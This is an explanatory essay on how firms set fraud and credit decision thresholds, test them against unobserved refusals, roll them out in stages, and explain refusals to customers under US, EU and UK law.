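*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant payments, offers a convenient set of assumptions about manual review, though it states that nobody has measured these values. It assumes that half of all reviews take less than six minutes and that some long ones bring the average to about seven. It also assumes that an analyst stops 85% of the account takeovers in the queue but only 55% of the scams in which the victim approved the payment, and wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate payments.

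In the euro business, a false decline costs €60 and each review costs €5. Review is therefore the cheapest option for scam scores between about 0.06 and 0.37. For takeovers, where analysts do better, the range is 0.04 to 0.61. Both ranges extend above and below 0.24. Alder's existing review band stops at the refusal line, which is reasonable for card payments. For slower decisions, such as loans, claims and large transfers, a person should review some of the cases that a single threshold would refuse.

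The firm usually has too few analysts to review the whole range. The euro business has 5,500 payments a month between 0.05 and 0.24 alone, which at seven minutes each is about 640 hours, or four full-time analysts. If Alder can pay for only two, they should review the cases nearest 0.24. At that score, approving and refusing each cost about €46 on average, so a review saves the most. For a suspected scam scoring 0.07, it saves less than a euro.

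Many fraud teams lower the threshold until the review queue is full. *PixSim* does this too, with enough alerts to keep five analysts busy and a sixth analyst to give the queue some slack. This is practical, but it means that who gets reviewed depends on the staffing budget. If half the team leaves, the firm has to approve the unreviewed cases, refuse them or let them wait, and it should decide in advance which to do. Butler and colleagues calculate a set of good settings beforehand, so that Amazon can switch between them when the number of investigators changes.

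A firm with several detectors can also exceed its review capacity even when each detector looks reasonable on its own. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for software agents that spend money, found that seven detectors, each allowed a 10% rate of false alarms, together sent 47% of cases to review. The limit on false alarms therefore has to apply to the combined decision. This matters to any bank that has spent years adding fixed rules alongside its model.

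Who reviews which case also makes some difference. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that the best analyst should get the cases that others are most likely to get wrong, because sending her every case only creates a queue. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built a system that assigns cases this way without exceeding each person's workload limit. They tested it with teams of nine simulated analysts, so how much a real team would gain is still unknown.

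### When the scores are wrong

The cost rule requires the score to be a true probability. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of models for financial risk, treats calibration as a precondition for cost-based thresholds. It suggests adjusting the raw outputs by fitting a curve, a method called Platt scaling, and checking the result with a chart of predicted against actual rates.

A calibration error has the same effect as changing the cost figure without telling anyone. If only 12% of payments that score 0.24 are fraudulent, Alder is refusing payments as though a false decline cost €26 rather than the €60 in the approved document.

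Training data is a common source of error. Because fraud is rare, teams often discard most of the legitimate payments before training a model, which makes its fraud scores too high. Elkan derived the correction. Suppose 5% of the payments in the training sample are fraudulent, against 0.2% in the euro business. An uncorrected score of 0.24 then corresponds to a real probability of about 1.2%. The model still ranks payments in the right order, so the usual measures of accuracy look fine even though the threshold is off by a factor of twenty.

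Scores that are right on average can also be wrong for one group. If recent immigrants who score 0.24 commit fraud only 10% of the time, Alder is treating a false decline as if it cost €21 for them and €60 for everyone else. This is hard to check. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a US lending platform, had to infer demographics from people's names because lenders are not allowed to collect protected characteristics. Its main analysis covers 79,251 loans that the platform approved and paid out in 2019, so it leaves out the people the platform turned away.

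A low credit score can help cause the default it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, compared consumers around a 14-day cut-off that affects whether an extra credit inquiry counts against them. A counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. People with clean records defaulted no more often as a result, but among those with past credit problems, the default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. For that group, at least 13% of the link between scores and default was self-fulfilling. A calibration check can't detect this effect, because the predicted defaults do happen.

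Even a well-calibrated model goes out of date. If fraud in the euro business halves and nothing else changes, a score of 0.24 will correspond to a fraud probability of about 0.14. Alder would find out late because the main evidence of card fraud is the chargeback, which returns money to a cardholder after a successful dispute, and disputes take time.

Fraudsters also probe for gaps and adapt to the threshold. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudulent orders tend to gather just below the threshold at which Amazon investigates, so scores in that region understate the risk. *FraudFox* gives extra weight to recent cases near the threshold when it updates the model. A team without such a system can at least track the fraud rate just below its threshold separately, because changes in fraudsters' behavior will probably show up there first.

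### The refused cases nobody sees

All these checks compare scores with actual outcomes, but the outcome usually can't be observed after a refusal. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a lending model's accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

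Fraud research also lacks evidence of how many blocked payments were legitimate. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a fraud detector on 16,140 real payments, 813 of them fraudulent, but the dataset includes only payments that the company's earlier controls had allowed.

A lender may have no repayment outcomes for a whole range of credit scores. LendingClub, a US online lender, published data on both the applications it declined and the loans it made. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) counts 1,839,397 applications and 223,102 loans for 2014. The lowest credit score among the funded loans was 662, and two-thirds of the declined applications fell below it. LendingClub's records therefore contain no repayment outcomes for a score range that includes more than a million applications. The recorded amounts can also differ in meaning. *Hidden Tails* (2026) notes that in the 2012 files,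 the amount on a declined application is what the person requested, while the credit department may have reduced the amount on a loan.

One lender, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, some of whom had worked at Monedo, compared these loans with 39,579 that it had approved in the normal way. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 39% of the normal loans and 66% of the random ones.

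So the model picked better borrowers than random selection would have. The comparison also roughly indicates its rate of false declines. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If the same rates held throughout, between 16% and 27% of the people it refused would have repaid. Monedo could not have checked that figure without the random sample.

The gap can also widen over time. A lender that retrains its model only on the people it accepted sees fewer and fewer defaults. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) covers this cycle with two types of model and three sets of loan data. Measured accuracy rose while the share of defaulters that the models caught collapsed, so a manager who watched only accuracy would have thought the models were improving.

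### Letting some refused cases through

The most direct remedy is a hold-out group. The firm randomly selects a small share of the cases it would refuse, lets them through and waits to see the outcomes. This method assumes little beyond random selection and outcomes that eventually become known.

At a threshold of 0.24, Alder's euro business refuses 2,500 payments a month. Letting through 2% of them means 50 payments, of which about 22 will be fraudulent, at a cost of €4,180. The other 28 are from honest customers, and letting them through is worth €1,680 by the complaints team's figure, so the net cost is €2,500 a month. Because the sample is small, the estimated share of fraud could easily be off by 14 percentage points after one month and by 4 after a year. Checking several customer groups separately would need a larger sample or a longer test.

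Alder can learn more for the same money by sampling unevenly. Letting through a payment that scores exactly 0.24 costs nothing on average, because the rule defines the threshold that way. Alder might therefore let through one in five payments just above the threshold, counting each as five, and one in a hundred near the top of the scale, counting each as a hundred. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes more elaborate schemes that favour cases where the model's prediction is least certain. Alder would learn faster from these, but a plain random sample is much easier to explain to an auditor.

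Some cases, such as cards reported stolen, should never be in the group. The firm, not the cardholder, has to bear any loss from the experiment.

Credit is a harder case because the experiment can hurt the people in it. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how severe the feedback problem was, at almost no cost to the lender. That is encouraging for small loans, but I doubt it would be cheap for a mortgage lender. The lender's cost also excludes the cost to borrowers.

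A lender can limit the harm by choosing the group only from applicants who are just past the threshold and whose repayments look affordable. It then learns whether the threshold is slightly wrong, but it learns nothing about applicants far past it.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

*Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), written at Meta, notes that product or regulatory constraints often rule out a hold-out group, and that having staff label blocked payments by hand is slow and unreliable. It instead matches each blocked payment with the ten approved payments closest to it in predicted risk, and uses the fraud rate among those matches as an estimate for the blocked payments.

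Tocker tested the method on a public set of 284,807 European card payments with known outcomes, pretending to block the 100 riskiest and estimating what share of them were fraudulent. The estimates were off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 10 for a more familiar method that matches payments on their chance of being blocked. The method Tocker tested assumes that blocked and approved payments with the same recorded features behave alike, and that close matches exist. Close matches may not exist under a strict threshold, because no payments with a risk score of 0.9 are approved. In simulations where Tocker gave the method the wrong model of fraud, error margins that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 75% of the time.

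Lenders have long used a similar practice, called reject inference, to guess how refused applicants would have repaid. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, point out that traditional versions often assume refused applicants behave like accepted ones. Their method assigns outcomes only to the refused applicants who most resemble accepted ones.

Kozodoi and colleagues could check such guesses against Monedo's random sample. Of the nine correction methods they used to train models, only four ranked better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. Their own method ranked best and cut the share of bad loans among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter raised that share to 31.4%.

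They had more success in predicting how well a model would do. Their procedure gives each refused applicant a random outcome, with odds based on her old score, and measures the model's performance on all applicants. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The typical error in the predicted share of bad loans fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. This result is more useful to a firm choosing a threshold, because the firm has to know how many bad loans each threshold would let in. But Monedo was a favourable case. It approved loans automatically, so its records explained nearly all of its decisions. The old scores are less reliable for this purpose at a bank where staff override them for reasons they don't write down.

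Bücker's results show how unreliable it can be to infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A German bank had recorded 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. One established inference method needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the bank's decision. Bücker tested all 13 recorded characteristics and found none that qualified. A 2013 study that Bücker co-wrote had applied this method to the same data, using months at the current address. That characteristic turned out to have almost no power to predict repayment. The 2013 estimate implied that a good applicant's odds of acceptance were 939 times a bad applicant's. Bücker's reanalysis gives a range from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

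He also proves that this is to be expected. A lender that makes the best possible use of its data to predict default will already be using every characteristic that helps, so none is left over. A lender with a better scorecard can therefore learn less from this method about the people it refused.

### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Where people decide some of the cases, their disagreements provide free evidence about the risk of refused applicants. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two reviewers. The lenient reviewer approves 700, of which 56 default, and the strict one approves 500, of which 20 default. The lenient reviewer's 200 extra approvals account for 36 extra defaults, so the estimated default rate among applicants whom only the strict reviewer would refuse is 18%.

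*Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual on the technique, sets out two main conditions. Applications must be assigned to reviewers at random or close to it, and the assignment may affect the outcome only through the decision. A lenient reviewer who also grants smaller loans breaks the second condition, because a smaller loan is easier to repay. The arithmetic above also requires that the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one would. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines when such comparisons are enough to determine a model's error rate for all applicants, including those refused.

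The method takes almost no extra work if the firm already assigns cases at random and records who decided each one. But it gives no information about applicants whom even the most lenient reviewer refuses, and it can't be used where a system refuses everyone above a line, because then decision-makers never disagree. For automatic declines, a small hold-out group is worth the expense. The statistical estimates are most useful as a supplement, for instance to spot a change before the chargebacks arrive.

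### Launching in stages

A firm can introduce a new model gradually to limit the harm from its mistakes while the firm is still finding them. Alder might write the following plan for its euro business. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but the team should set them before each stage begins, because after months of work people can see almost any result as a reason to carry on.

| Stage | What the model does | Stop if |
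|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running | Scores every payment while the old process decides | Actual fraud in any score band is under half or over twice what the scores predict, overall or for any large customer group |
| 2. Referral | Sends payments scoring 0.24 or more to analysts, who decide | Analysts clear more than 70% of them (the scores predict 56%), or the queue outgrows the team |
| 3. Highest band only | Declines automatically at 0.80 or more; analysts keep the rest | More than 30% of the hold-out payments in this band prove legitimate |
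| 4. Widening | Moves the line to 0.60, then 0.40, then 0.24 | Less than 24% of the hold-out payments in the newly added slice prove fraudulent |

Silent running is inexpensive and catches crude errors, such as a failure to correct the score for the training sample. It has to last long enough for disputes to come in. It can't show how payments refused by the old rules would have turned out, unless Alder lets some of those through as well. It also can't show how fraudsters will adapt, because nothing has changed for them yet.

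In the referral stage, Alder learns how much work the threshold creates. Reviewing the 2,500 payments a month would take about 290 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. The analysts review card payments after they have been approved, as in Alder's existing review band.

The hold-out group has to start in the third stage, when automatic refusal begins. If the scores are right, fewer than one in five customers refused at 0.80 and above should be innocent. If the share in the hold-out group turns out to be much higher, Alder will find out after wrongly refusing relatively few people.

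As the team widens the range of payments it refuses, it should check each new slice separately. Of all payments scoring above 0.24, 44% are fraudulent, and that average could stay high even if refusing most of the last slice were a mistake. The cost rule applies to the last payment refused, and refusing it stops saving money when its chance of fraud falls to 24%. The slices are small, and Alder needs roughly 220 hold-out payments in a slice to tell a fraud rate of 30% from one of 24% with reasonable confidence, so a step may take several months. The team should also watch payments scoring just below each new threshold, in case fraudsters have moved there.

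If a step fails and the firm stops the rollout, it returns to the previous threshold and contacts the customers refused during that step. Once the model is fully live, each further change to the threshold needs its own approval.

Firms that skip these steps usually cite a fraud wave, and sometimes that is a good reason. Bank of America launched its filter for cards carrying unemployment benefits under that kind of pressure, and many of the people it locked out were entitled to the money. A firm under attack can still limit the damage by setting an emergency threshold to expire after, say, 72 hours and running a hold-out group from the first hour. Whoever decides whether to extend the threshold then has some outcomes to review, even if they are only customers confirming their own payments.

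## Giving the customer reasons for a refusal

Once a threshold is in use, the firm has to explain the refusals it causes. A customer can't tell from a score of 0.34 why she was refused. She needs to know which facts counted against her, so that she can correct a wrong one or improve her chances next time. Lenders owe the fullest explanations, and must give some of them even to applicants who never ask. A firm that blocks a payment for suspected fraud may owe the customer almost no explanation.

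### What a US lender must tell the applicant

Two federal laws apply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires anyone who refuses a consumer because of a credit report to tell her about the report. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the ECOA requirement is meant to make the lender's decision transparent and guard against discrimination, while the FCRA requirement alerts the consumer to negative information that she may want to correct. A lender can meet both requirements in one letter.

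The ECOA's detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The same limit applies to giving notice after it refuses an incomplete application or takes adverse action on an existing account. If the applicant doesn't accept a counteroffer, such as $5,000 instead of $10,000, the limit is 90 days.

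The letter must state the decision, identify the lender and the agency that oversees it, and set out the ban on discrimination. The lender can either give its reasons at once or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders with no more than 150 applications a year may do all this orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks in writing.

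A lender's reasons for a refusal must be specific and include the principal ones. It can't simply write that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or qualifying score. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

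The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short, and it doesn't have to reveal its pass mark or the figure it recorded for the applicant. A woman who has lived at the same address for 12 years could get a refusal letter citing length of residence and never learn that the lender had recorded 12 months.

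The reasons a lender must give also depend on how it refused the application. If a fixed rule rejected it, for instance because of a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that specific factor. If the refusal was based on the score alone, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the application fell in the review band and a person then refused it, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's review. The lender's system therefore has to record how each application was decided.

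When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the FCRA requires the lender to make a second set of disclosures, even if the applicant doesn't ask for them. The sample letters in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* name the credit bureau and explain that it did not make the decision. They also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report within 60 days and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries.

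The factors listed with a credit bureau's score explain that score and do not replace the lender's own reasons, so an applicant may receive two lists that don't match. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers insurers, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers them only if they also lend. An insurer that refuses cover because of a credit report must therefore tell the applicant about the report, but these two laws don't require it to give its own reasons.

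### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form when the true reason isn't listed.

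The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency is cutting back enforcement and now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the compliance burden. The notice identifies no error in either circular and describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons, which Congress imposed. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains the specific reasons for the action taken. The statute has no exception for models that the lender can't explain. The rule against ticking the nearest reason also still applies, because it is in Appendix C. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit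 references".

Lenders and applicants lost the agency's view of some hard cases. In one, a model refuses an applicant because of her profession. The 2023 circular said that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be a violation, and the surviving commentary leads to the same result because the model didn't score income. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where she shops. The circular said that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague and called for details such as the type of shop or goods. Regulation B requires a specific reason but doesn't settle how specific it must be, so a lender can now defend the vaguer phrase more easily.

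A lender that takes this as permission to send vague letters still faces some risk, because state attorneys general, other federal regulators and refused applicants can pursue it even if the CFPB does not.

A larger change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Until then, the regulation recognised disparate impact claims, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without adequate business justification. The CFPB now maintains that the ECOA does not cover such claims. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), confirms that the new rule did not change the requirements for adverse action notices. The NCLC is an advocacy group that strongly opposes the rule, so it would have had good reason to point out any weakening of the notice duty.

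The rule does limit what an applicant can do with the reasons. Suppose a lender gives "type of occupation" as its main reason, and that factor excludes far more women than men. Under the CFPB's reading, a woman suing under the ECOA would now have to show that the lender meant to disadvantage women. She may have a better chance under state lending laws or the federal Fair Housing Act, which may still allow disparate impact claims, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

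The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the rule in a federal court in Washington. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Both lawsuits seek to restore the old protections, so the duty to give reasons should survive whichever side wins.

### Finding the main reasons on a scorecard

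A lender that uses a points-based scorecard can see how many points an applicant got for each factor, but it still needs a baseline to compare them with. Suppose a higher score means a safer borrower, the pass mark is 180, and one applicant scores 153.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
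| 1. Payment record | 45 | 70 | 25 | 55 | 10 |
| 2. Debts relative to income | 50 | 52 | 2 | 66 | 16 |
| 3. Time in current job | 38 | 40 | 2 | 50 | 12 |
| 4. Recent credit inquiries | 20 | 20 | 0 | 27 | 7 |
| Total | 153 | 182 | 29 | 198 | 45 |

The woman's main problem is her payment record if the lender compares her with applicants who only just passed, but if it compares her with all applicants, her debts come first and her payment record third. The official commentary expressly accepts both methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore legally give her different main reasons for refusing her.

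The first comparison is usually more useful to an applicant who wants to reapply, because it shows how she differs from people the lender only just accepted. At this lender, those people tend to have a strong payment record and middling results elsewhere. But even if she is given the right main reason, acting on it alone may not be enough. If she raised her payment record to their average of 70 points, her total would be 178, and she would still need two more points from her debts or her time in the job.

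The table also shows why a lender shouldn't automatically print four reasons. Under the first method, the fourth reason would be recent credit inquiries, on which she did exactly as well as people the lender approved. If the lender listed it, she might put off a useful application elsewhere to fix a problem she doesn't have.

A lender should choose one comparison in advance and apply it to every customer. If staff can choose case by case, they will be tempted to pick whichever comparison keeps an awkward factor out of the refusal letter.

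### Reasons from machine-learned scores

Machine-learned models make refusals harder to explain because the effect of one factor often depends on the others. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose estimated chance of default is above 17%. Its model gives a typical applicant 4%. A short time in the job alone raises that to 6%, and heavy credit card use alone raises it to 10%. If an applicant has both, the model's estimate is 24%, so the lender refuses her. The two factors add 20 percentage points together, but would add 2 and 6 separately.

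Shapley values are a way of dividing up those 20 points. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share the gains of cooperation among players in a game, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them to explain predictions in software called SHAP, now a common choice for this purpose. The method starts from the typical applicant and swaps in the real applicant's factors one at a time, in every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect:

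value of factor *i* = average, over all orders, of (score once *i* is added − score just before).

If the short job is counted first, it adds 2 points and the card use adds 18. If the card use is counted first, it adds 6 and the job adds 14. On average the job adds 8 points and the card use adds 12, so card use is the main reason. These averages always add up to the full difference, here 20 points.

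On a simple scorecard, the order in which factors are considered makes no difference, because each factor adds the same number of points regardless of the others. Shapley values then equal the shortfalls in the table, and they match one of the two official methods, depending on the comparison group. However, the commentary doesn't mention Shapley values, and if a model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, there is no official calculation to check them against.

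The comparison group matters at least as much for these models. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone it only just approved, who scores 10% and also uses her cards heavily but has been in her job for years. Time in the job now accounts for the whole 14-point difference and card use for none of it, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

Related factors also make it harder to tell which ones led to a refusal. To measure the effect of leaving out a factor, the method has to fill in some value for it. If it uses a value chosen independently of the rest of the application, the model may end up scoring an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year credit history. If it uses only values that fit the rest of the application, it can attribute part of the refusal to a factor the model never uses. For example, it might attribute part of the effect of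 a low income to job title, because the two are correlated. A US lender can't give job title as a reason in that case, because the reasons must relate to factors it actually scored.

The ranking also depends on how the lender groups its data. A model might have five measures of card use that each add 3 points of risk, and one measure of income that adds 8. Income ranks first if the lender lists each measure separately, but card use ranks first if its five measures are grouped, because together they add 15 points. Random sampling can also affect the ranking. Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so some versions of the method evaluate only a random sample of them, and two runs on the same application can then give a different order for factors that add similar amounts of risk.

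In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared several popular explanation methods and found that they often identified different features as the most important. The practitioners they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the results and often relied on rules of thumb.

Explanations can also be rigged. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate to explain a model's decisions. The explanations therefore cited harmless features. These models were built to deceive, so they are poor evidence about honest lenders, but they show that an auditor can't rule out discrimination by reading a model's explanations.

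Counterfactual explanations tell the applicant what change would have led to approval, without dividing up the score. This is closer to what most people want to know. In the example, a longer time in the job would have brought her down to 10%, and lighter card use to 6%. Either change would have been enough, so both explanations are correct, but the lender should prefer the one she can act on. Here that is card use, because she can pay down a card this year but has no way to speed up her time in the job.

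A counterfactual explanation can become out of date. If a lender lowers its limit from 17% to 9% while an applicant builds up time in her job, she will be refused again when she reapplies at 10%. Lenders should date these explanations and make clear that approval isn't guaranteed.

A lender can check the reasons it gives with little work. It can rerun the method on a sample of past refusals, then retrain the model on slightly different data and see how often the main reason changes. It can also improve the named factor in each application and confirm that the score improves. If the main reason changes in a third of cases, the lender should use a simpler model or broader categories of reasons, as long as the reasons are still specific enough to meet the legal requirements.

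### What European applicants can demand

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". When she tried to enforce that decision, the enforcing court asked the EU's Court of Justice exactly what information the company had to give her.

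The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (summarised in the court's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court suggested that it could be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

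A lender that uses a gradient boosting model could give an applicant a printout of all 500 decision trees, with their thousands of branches. This description would be complete but would tell her almost nothing. A sentence such as "we consider your payment history and other factors" has the opposite problem, because anyone can understand it but it doesn't reveal what data the company used about her or how. For the scorecard applicant, a good answer might list the four factors, give the data behind each, show that she scored 153 against a pass mark of 180, and explain that a clean payment record would have earned her most of the missing 27 points.

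Credit bureaus often object that explaining a refusal would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that objects must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general rule denying customers access to trade secrets. However, a customer refused a €10 phone contract may not want to wait for a decision.

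The GDPR is one of three EU laws that give a refused borrower information:

| Law | What the firm must tell her unasked | What she can get on request |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | That it makes solely automated decisions with significant effects, with meaningful information about their logic and consequences | The same information under her right of access, normally within a month |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) | That it has refused her; where relevant, that the assessment was automated and how to contest it | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review by a person |
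| AI Act | That it is using a high-risk AI system to make or help make the decision | Under Article 86, the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive is the latest of these laws to take effect. Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many interest-free and buy-now-pay-later deals, but not mortgages. Customers have a right to an explanation whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their personal data, so a lender must explain an automated score even if a clerk used it to decide on the refusal.

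Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part, if they were based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the customer considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Its right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so customers refused an ordinary consumer loan will probably rely mainly on the new directive. Article 86 could matter more for life and health insurance.

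Under the original timetable, Article 86 would apply from August 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027. A customer might argue that she already has the right to an explanation, though she would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

US lenders must give their main reasons for a refusal but don't have to explain how they used them. An EU applicant is entitled to a fuller explanation but usually has to ask for it, sometimes from a credit bureau she has never heard of. If the bureau's score largely determined the decision, as in the SCHUFA case, the bureau can't send her to the lender for the explanation.

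### Testing explanations on consumers

UK financial regulation has no specific rule on explaining AI credit decisions, but the FCA expects firms to give customers information they can understand and use. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study by FCA researchers, tested whether explanations help people notice mistakes. The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five invented credit applications. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

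Of the five decisions, one was a correct approval, one was a correct refusal and three were wrong refusals. In the first wrong refusal, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In the second, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the result for the first explanation and how much the others differed from it, in percentage points.

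| | Data list | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the missing factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident and did worse overall. Belton and colleagues suggest that once people see the rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. This explanation fits the large drop in performance when they added the rule, but their experiment wasn't designed to test it.

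The results may not fully carry over to real refusals because participants judged strangers' applications. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of these explanations is better than none. The mix of cases favoured people who were suspicious of refusals, since someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, close to the best group's average. But people in every group accepted the correct refusal about 94% of the time, so the fuller explanations didn't lead to many baseless challenges.

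Even so, the experiment supports including the applicant's own data in the letter. More than nine in ten participants in each group caught the false debt collection account, because they could compare the algorithm's data with the applicant's profile. If a US letter gives only "collection action or judgment" as a reason, the applicant has to order her credit report before she can make that comparison. The lender could easily add "one account, opened March 2025".

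Customers are much less reliable at finding faults in the model's logic. Even in the best group, nearly half missed the third error. Firms have to look for those faults themselves and can't treat few complaints as evidence that the model is sound.

### How much to reveal about suspected fraud

In the US, a card issuer that blocks a payment usually doesn't have to give reasons. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, refusing credit at the point of sale is not adverse action if the circumstances suggest fraud, such as heavy use of a card in a short time. Alder Card therefore owed no notice to the woman whose camera order it refused. If it had closed her credit card account over the same suspicion, it would generally have owed her one, because the exclusion covers refused purchases, not account closures. A lender must also give reasons if it turns down a loan application because it suspects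 a stolen identity. A frozen current account usually involves no credit, so the ECOA doesn't entitle the customer to reasons, though they may be entitled to documents if they later dispute a payment.

The EU's 2015 payment services directive, which the UK wrote into its own law, requires a bank that blocks a card to tell the customer and give its reasons before or immediately after the block. The bank may withhold this information if disclosing it would compromise justified security measures or break another law. Whether customers get an explanation therefore depends largely on how broadly banks interpret these two exceptions.

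The security argument against giving reasons is that fraudsters can learn from them. A thief who learns that the new device triggered the refusal can stop experimenting with the amount, the shop and the time of day and concentrate on imitating the customer's phone. He can also use this information to try again with hundreds of stolen cards, whereas an honest customer may need an explanation only once in several years.

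Withholding reasons protects less than it appears to, because fraudsters can learn from the refusal itself. If an issuer blocks everything above a fixed amount somewhere between $1 and $1,024, a thief can find the limit in ten attempts by halving the range each time, without seeing a reason. Butler and colleagues found that fraudulent orders at Amazon cluster just below the score at which the company investigates, which suggests that fraudsters learn a good deal by trial and error. Limiting the number of attempts probably does more to stop them than withholding reasons from everyone.

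Withholding reasons also harms honest customers, which fraud teams seldom consider. Half of Alder's automatic declines are false, so a policy of giving no reasons leaves as many honest customers as fraudsters without an explanation.

The legal argument against giving reasons is based on bans on alerting suspects. A US bank may not tell a customer that it has reported her to the authorities for suspicious activity. In the UK, bank staff can commit a crime by revealing such a report if this is likely to harm an investigation, and EU law has a similar ban. These laws protect the report and the investigation, but they don't forbid a bank to explain that it blocked a purchase because the delivery address was new. Most refused card payments never lead to a report.

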